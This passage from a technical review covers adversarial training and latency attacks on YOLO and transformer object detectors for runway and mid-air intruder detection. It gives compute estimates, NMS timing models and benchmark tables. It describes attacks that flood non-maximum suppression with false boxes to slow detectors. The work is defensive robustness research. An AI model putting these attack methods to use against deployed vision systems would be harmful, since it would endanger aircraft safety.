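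Even the largest total is modest for an aircraft manufacturer. Eight GPUs would finish 370 GPU-hours of work in about two days, since they can compute attacks on different images in parallel. However, the team has to repeat the work whenever it changes the detector and needs to rebuild the attacks against it.

Attacking the roughly 110,000 images in LARD 2.0 with OSFD would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. Attacking the 3.3 million labelled frames in AOT, the intruder data set, would take about 15,600 GPU-hours even with EBAD. A team training an intruder detector on stored attacks would have to choose a small part of the data to attack.

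### Image resolution

Image resolution can increase training computation more than the choice of attack does. A convolutional network repeats the same calculation at every position in the image, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Doubling both width and height roughly quadruples the computation in each pass.

LARD's synthetic images have 6.5 million pixels at full size, 15.8 times as many as a 640 × 640 input. Ducoffe and colleagues expect users to crop 300 rows from both the top and the bottom to remove a watermark, which leaves 2,448 × 2,048 pixels, or 12.2 times as many as the 640 × 640 input.

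If the benchmark's attack times applied to 640 × 640 images, attacking the cropped LARD images at full resolution would take about 830 GPU-hours with EBAD, 2,200 with OSFD and 4,100 with CAA. CAA would take about three weeks on eight GPUs. The VOC photographs are typically smaller, at about 500 × 375 pixels, so the real figures could be higher.

Resolution affects vision transformers even more, because each patch exchanges information with every other patch. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 640 × 640 image has 1,600 patches and a cropped LARD image has 19,584, so the LARD image has about 150 times as many pairs of patches. Li, Angelov and colleagues therefore almost certainly shrank the images for their ViT-L/16 network, though they don't give the input size.

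Shrinking the images reduces computation but makes distant runways and aircraft, which are already the hardest to detect, even harder to detect. Training on 640 × 640 crops around the target would keep the detail with about a twelfth of the computation, but the detector would be trained on much less of the background where it must avoid false alarms.

### Training half a percent of the weights

The runway study reduced communication and memory use by freezing its backbone, so that each client trains about 1.5 million parameters instead of 307 million. At four bytes per parameter, a client sends about 6 megabytes to the server in each round instead of 1.2 gigabytes. The study trained with SGD with momentum, which stores a gradient and a running average for each trained parameter. These take about 12 megabytes for the trained layers, compared with 2.5 gigabytes for the full network.

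The saving in computation is much smaller. The scale-and-shift layers are spread throughout the network, and to reach the earliest of them the gradient has to travel back through all the frozen layers. Freezing a layer saves only the multiplication that computes the gradient of its weights, about a third of the work in a pass. Training also still has to store the network's intermediate features, because each scale layer needs them to compute its gradient. The memory these features use grows with image size and doesn't depend on how many weights are frozen.

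Online attacks would also limit the savings from freezing layers. In ordinary fine-tuning, an engineer who trains only the last layer can run the frozen layers once, store their output and reuse it in every epoch. In online adversarial training, the whole network has to run at every update because the images change each time and the attack needs a gradient that reaches the pixels. K-step PGD would still take K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning of the same layers.

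Li, Angelov and colleagues ran their experiments on Tesla V100 graphics processors in a university cluster. They don't say how many they used or for how long, but the training schedule gives some idea of the scale. Pre-training on 35,000 road images for 300 epochs takes 10.5 million image passes. Fine-tuning on 14,000 runway images for 100 epochs takes 2.8 million if each clean image has one attacked copy, or 11.2 million if it has one for each of the seven attacks. PBCAT's training on COCO took about 5.7 million. The runway passes can't be converted into hours because the paper doesn't give the input size, and the counts exclude the work of building the attacked images.

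## Measurements of detection latency on embedded hardware

Adversarial training changes a detector's weights but not its layers, so the network does as much calculation per image as before. *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed a YOLOv5s on a Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and drones. It took 19.2 milliseconds (ms) per image with ordinary weights and 20.0 ms with adversarially trained ones. Detection can still slow down if engineers choose a larger network, larger images or an extra module to recover lost accuracy, or if more candidate boxes reach non-maximum suppression (NMS). An attacker can deliberately flood NMS with boxes, and in the same study adversarial training raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second.

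### The same layers with new weights

The supplement to *Can't Slow Me Down* compares ordinary and adversarially trained weights for YOLOv5s and YOLOv8s on four devices, using both ONNX Runtime and TensorRT on each. The adversarially trained detector was faster in 11 of the 16 comparisons and slower in 5, and the times never differed by more than about 5 percent. The choice of software mattered much more. On the Orin NX, the ordinary YOLOv5s took 30.3 ms with ONNX Runtime and 19.2 ms with TensorRT.

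Adversarial training may change latency on some specialised chips that skip multiplications by zero, because the number of zeros inside a network depends on its weights. Ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) generally do not skip zeros in this way, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow neural networks down. A team that plans to use a zero-skipping chip should time the adversarially trained weights on it.

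### Slower designs that recover accuracy

A larger or newer network can make up for the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. On clean VOC photographs, Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained YOLOv8s scores 72.6 mAP, almost the same as an undefended YOLOv5s (73.3). With TensorRT on the Orin NX, the hardened YOLOv8s is also no slower, taking 18.0 ms per image against 19.2 ms for the undefended YOLOv5s. On the older Jetson Xavier NX, however, switching to the hardened YOLOv8s raises the time from 30.8 to 40.0 ms, too slow for a camera that takes 30 frames per second and so leaves 33.3 ms per image. On COCO photographs, the hardened YOLOv8s is still less accurate than the undefended YOLOv5s, scoring 45.7 against 51.3.

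Extra layers can add a lot of latency for a small gain in accuracy. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection*, built a detector called RT-DETR with backbones of 50 and 101 layers. The deeper one raised AP on COCO from 53.1 to 54.3 but cut the speed on a T4 server GPU from 108 to 74 frames per second, so each image took 46 percent longer. Adversarial training often lowers AP by several times the 1.2 points gained.

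Higher resolution helps with distant aircraft but adds even more latency, because running time, like training computation, grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. A detector that takes 18 ms on a 640 × 640 image would need about 72 ms at 1,280 × 1,280 and about 220 ms (fewer than 5 frames per second) for a 2,448 × 2,048 frame from the AOT intruder data set. The number of candidate boxes grows in the same proportion, from 8,400 at 640 × 640 to about 103,000 for the full AOT frame in a YOLO detector with one candidate per grid cell.

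Engineers may also lower the confidence threshold to offset the lower scores after adversarial training. This adds little latency on ordinary images. Zhao and colleagues measured the main step of NMS for a YOLOv8 on the T4, excluding the filtering and sorting before it.

| Confidence threshold | AP on COCO | Main NMS step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.2 | 1.06 |
| 0.01 | 52.4 | 1.73 |
| 0.001 | 52.9 | 2.36 |

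Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 raises AP by 1.7 points and adds 1.3 ms. NMS takes longer for older YOLO versions that start from several preset box shapes per cell, since the ones Zhao and colleagues tested produce about three times as many boxes. They also point out that published YOLO speeds usually leave out NMS.

### How NMS uses up the frame budget

In each round, NMS compares the highest-scoring box with all the boxes that remain. If few boxes overlap enough to be deleted, n boxes need about n²/2 comparisons, or about 5,000 for 100 boxes and 50 million for 10,000. Wang and colleagues therefore model NMS time as constant up to some number of boxes and proportional to n² above that number.

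Their YOLOv5s measurements on the Orin NX give a worked example. With TensorRT, the undefended detector takes 19.2 ms on a clean image and 87.7 ms under attack, so the attack adds 68.5 ms. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of boxes behind that figure. If it was 10,000, the quadratic rule gives these times:

| Boxes reaching NMS | Added time (ms) | Total per image (ms) | Frames per second |
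|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 19.9 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 46 |
| 4,500 | 13.9 | 33.1 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 68.5 | 87.7 | 11 |
| 20,000 | 274 | 293 | 3 |

The detector meets the 33.3 ms budget with up to about 4,500 boxes, so a defence can restore real-time speed without removing every false box. Removing 55 percent of the boxes would have been enough, whatever their true number was.

Wang and colleagues also include the time for moving boxes between the GPU and the main processor (CPU):

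α n² / S + β n / B < T − T_b

Here S is the speed of the overlap calculations, B the bandwidth between the two processors, T the time allowed per image, T_b the network's own time, and α and β are constants that engineers measure for each device. Solving for n gives the largest number of boxes that the device can handle:

n < (S / 2α) · ( √( β²/B² + 4α(T − T_b)/S ) − β/B )

The paper gives this limit on the number of boxes with a minus sign before the time term and without the final β/B. In that form, a longer time limit would allow fewer boxes, so engineers should use the corrected version.

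The main bottleneck depends on the hardware. On the two Jetson computers, which have 384 and 1,024 GPU cores, the overlap calculations take the most time. On desktop GPUs, moving data to and from the CPU takes most of the time, so a faster GPU alone doesn't solve the problem. *Latency Attack Resilience in Object Detectors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the slowdown to minor page faults, short interruptions in which the operating system maps memory that a program is trying to use.

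A cap on the number of boxes is a simple protection, but it has to come before the slow step. Gu, Gao and colleagues distinguish caps on the work that enters a slow step from caps on the results that leave it. A limit of 300 final detections, a common YOLO setting, doesn't reduce NMS time if NMS has already processed every box, but a limit before NMS does. Wang and colleagues object that the right number is hard to choose, because a low limit can discard real objects in crowded scenes. That matters less for runways, since an approach image rarely shows more than a few. The harder problem is that an attacker can give thousands of false boxes higher scores than the real runway, and the detector would then finish on time but discard the runway.

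### Latency attacks

Wang and colleagues test three attacks that flood NMS with boxes. Daedalus fills the output with dense false detections. Phantom Sponge, the single-pattern attack from Winter and colleagues' benchmark, shrinks the false boxes so that they overlap less and NMS deletes fewer of them, while trying to keep the real detections. Overload raises the confidence of as many boxes as possible. To show that the delay can have serious consequences in a vehicle, Wang and colleagues cite SlowTrack, an attack on camera-based driving systems that raised the crash rate to 95 percent.

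All three attacks need false boxes with high confidence, so Wang and colleagues trained against attacks on the objectness loss instead of reproducing each one. To check that this was a fair substitute, they compared the detector's outputs under Overload and under an objectness attack. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction, was between 0.875 and 0.95 for most images, compared with below 0.2 for an attack on the class loss.

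They also found that false boxes appear on the background first, because making empty road or sky look like an object takes a smaller change than creating an extra box on a real object. They therefore perturb only the background during training, using a mask that sets the perturbation to zero over each object. The detector learns from the partly altered image with its correct labels. Training starts from a pretrained detector and uses four PGD steps with a budget of 1/255.

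Larger masks leave more of the image unaltered, which raises clean accuracy but lets more false boxes through. Wang and colleagues start with masks as large as the objects, train the detector, count the boxes and shrink the masks until the average count is within the device's limit. The printed pseudocode contradicts this description, because its loop continues only while the count is below the limit.

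### Accuracy after background-attentive training

The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 for VOC, COCO and BDD. BDD is a set of driving images with many small vehicles and pedestrians. "Worst attack" is the lowest score under any of the three attacks. YOLOv3t is a small version of YOLOv3.

| Detector | Images | Clean, ordinary | Clean, hardened | Relative loss | Worst attack, ordinary | Worst attack, hardened |
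|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3t | VOC | 55.8 | 48.5 | 13% | 2.4 | 33.3 |
| YOLOv3t | COCO | 36.5 | 25.8 | 29% | 0.2 | 18.7 |
| YOLOv3t | BDD | 30.4 | 18.3 | 40% | 0.1 | 15.6 |
| YOLOv5s | VOC | 73.3 | 68.9 | 6% | 4.5 | 50.3 |
| YOLOv5s | COCO | 51.3 | 43.6 | 15% | 7.9 | 33.4 |
| YOLOv5s | BDD | 50.7 | 34.6 | 32% | 4.7 | 25.1 |
| YOLOv8s | VOC | 82.5 | 72.6 | 12% | 6.8 | 66.1 |
| YOLOv8s | COCO | 57.7 | 45.7 | 21% | 10.9 | 42.0 |
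| YOLOv8s | BDD | 53.4 | 39.3 | 26% | 2.6 | 33.2 |

The 6 percent loss for YOLOv5s on VOC is the best result. Every detector loses the largest share of its score on the driving images, which fits the pattern for small objects in Li, Chen and Hu's experiments. This suggests that intruder detection could also suffer large losses, since its targets are even smaller and most of the image is empty sky.

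Wang and colleagues also trained the same detectors with Zhang and Wang's method and with Choi and Tian's objectness method. On VOC, these lowered YOLOv5s's clean score to 57.7 and 55.9, 11 to 13 points below its score when the objects were masked during training. On BDD, the scores were 34.0 and 33.8 with the two older methods and 34.6 with background-attentive training. Masking probably helps little on BDD because its objects are so small that the attack still alters nearly the whole image.

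The test attacks were much larger than the training attacks. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 640 × 640 image by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of about 4.3. The strongest test attacks had a norm of 70, about 16 times as large. Under weak attacks of norm 10, the undefended YOLOv5s still scored about 72 on VOC, compared with 69 for the hardened one. Under Overload, the hardened detector scored 68.6 at norm 20, 59.3 at 50 and 53.3 at 70. Its score was still falling at the largest norm tested, so 53.3 is not a lower limit.

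Wang and colleagues do not say whether they regenerated the attacks against the hardened model. They also do not report an attack designed to get past the defence, such as one that places many false boxes over the real objects, where the training attacks made no changes.

### Speed under attack

The hardened detectors took 13, 17 and 23 ms per image on the Orin NX for the three YOLO generations. The 43 frames per second in the headline result corresponds to the slowest of these times, and the starting speed of 13 frames per second is about 77 ms per image. The supplement gives fuller results for Overload with TensorRT, in milliseconds per image. These times don't exactly match those of the main experiment because the software differs.

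| Device | Detector | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Hardened, clean | Hardened, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Xavier NX | YOLOv5s | 30.8 | 418.5 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| Jetson Xavier NX | YOLOv8s | 42.2 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Jetson Orin NX | YOLOv5s | 19.2 | 87.7 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Jetson Orin NX | YOLOv8s | 18.2 | 21.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| 1650 Ti laptop | YOLOv5s | 14.1 | 64.9 | 14.2 | 14.0 |
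| 1650 Ti laptop | YOLOv8s | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| 4070 Ti Super desktop | YOLOv5s | 6.3 | 28.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| 4070 Ti Super desktop | YOLOv8s | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Before adversarial training, the attack substantially slowed only YOLOv5s, by a factor of 4.5 to 13.6. It never added more than 3.5 ms to YOLOv8s. After adversarial training, the attack did not noticeably slow either detector on any device.

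YOLOv8's smaller number of candidates explains part of the difference. Under the quadratic rule, a third as many boxes should add a ninth as much time, but on the Orin NX the attack added only a twentieth as much. The attack still cut YOLOv8s's accuracy on VOC from 82.5 to 7.7. Adversarial training would therefore do little for the speed of a YOLOv8-type runway detector, and the main reason to use it would be to preserve accuracy under attack.

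Detectors without NMS, such as YOLOv10 and YOLO26, avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues timed two transformer detectors, DETR and RT-DETR, on images with up to 100 objects, and the number of objects made almost no difference to latency. Both were slow on the Orin NX, at roughly 130 to 160 ms per image. The test images were grids of ordinary photographs, not attacked images.

A detector without NMS can still pass many false objects to later software, such as a tracker, whose computation increases with the number of objects. *TrackFlood* (2026) moves latency attacks from NMS-free detectors to trackers, so a fixed detector latency does not guarantee a fixed latency for the whole system.

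### Defences that add a module

Adversarial training adds nothing to the network, which gives it a latency advantage over many other defences. *TRACE*, a method for fine-tuning YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 against patches, makes this argument against defences that search for patches or certify the output, which often have high latency. The amount of timing evidence varies widely among the three added modules closest to aviation.

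The patch-recognising detector Ad_YOLO+ processes 18 frames per second, or about 56 ms per image, on a workstation with an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop card. Its developers, Gu and colleagues, describe this as comparable to the speed of the ordinary YOLOv5x. The patch layer therefore seems to add little latency, and most of the time goes into YOLOv5x, the largest of the five sizes they tried. Ad_YOLO+ already misses a 33.3 ms budget on the desktop card, before being moved to an onboard computer.

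Tang and Li give no running time for the graph block they added to YOLOv5s for airport images. They limited it to one round of message passing to save computation. The block sits after the second main stage of the network, which in a standard YOLOv5s has one position for every 8 × 8 pixels. A 512 × 512 image therefore has 4,096 positions, each with 12 neighbours, which makes about 49,000 messages. The neighbours depend only on position, so a program can work out the list once and reuse it for every image. An earlier block called ViG picks neighbours by feature similarity and must search again for each image. Tang and Li's block is probably faster than ViG for this reason, but the time it adds to YOLOv5s would have to be measured.

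In *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024) put a small network in front of a detector that finds vehicles from a drone. The network treats a patch as an obstruction and tries to restore the vehicle underneath. They trained it on texture images instead of adversarial patches, so engineers don't have to retrain it when they change the detector. The share of previously detected vehicles that patches could hide fell from 84 to 59 percent, averaged over seven detectors.

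The restoring network has about 1.2 million parameters, compared with 7 to 21 million in the detectors, and added about 4 percent to the processing time per image without any optimisation. Pathak and colleagues do not name the device. The percentage may be higher with a faster detector, because the restoring network takes a fixed time for a given image size. If it adds 2 ms to a 50 ms pipeline, or 4 percent, it would add 10 percent to a 20 ms pipeline.

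### Frame rates in landing and avoidance systems

Published speeds for aviation systems come from undefended networks. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a project of Stanford University and an Airbus research company, reports 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop. The network finds the four corners of a runway in a 224 × 224 pixel crop, while the full LARD images have more than 100 times as many pixels. Valentin and colleagues made the crops from the known runway positions, so the reported speed leaves out the detector that would have to find the runway first. That detector has to process far more pixels and is the part that adversarial training would protect.

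Kapoor and colleagues' ViSafe avoidance system runs at 8 frames per second, which leaves 125 ms to process each image. On an Orin NX, a hardened YOLO detector would easily meet that limit at 640 × 640 pixels, but a full AOT frame would take an estimated 220 ms. A team that raised the resolution to recover lost range would need faster hardware or would have to process only part of each image.

A short delay alone only slightly reduces an avoidance system's warning distance. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, the 68.5 ms that Overload adds to YOLOv5s on the Orin NX reduces that distance by 7 metres, and the 388 ms that it adds on the Xavier NX reduces it by 39 metres. A fall in detection range from 2,000 to 1,600 metres would reduce it by 400 metres.

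Delays can build up, though, if images wait in a queue. If a camera takes 30 images per second and the detector needs 87.7 ms for each, the detector finishes 114 of the 300 images taken in the first ten seconds. The last of these is 6.2 seconds old by then, and at the same closing speed the distance has shrunk by 620 metres since it was taken. A system that discards old images and always processes the newest would fall to 11 frames per second but stay nearly up to date. Gu, Gao and colleagues list such queues, the system's spare time and its response to a late result among the factors that decide whether a slow model makes the whole system fail.

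Reported averages and medians can hide how long the slowest images take. *GTR* (2026) compares the speed of recent detectors by median time per image, which is reasonable for a benchmark. For embedded systems, Gu, Gao and colleagues recommend comparing the worst-case time with the deadline. An aviation test would therefore need to report the longest time per image for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained detector, on clean and attacked images, with NMS and the tracker included.
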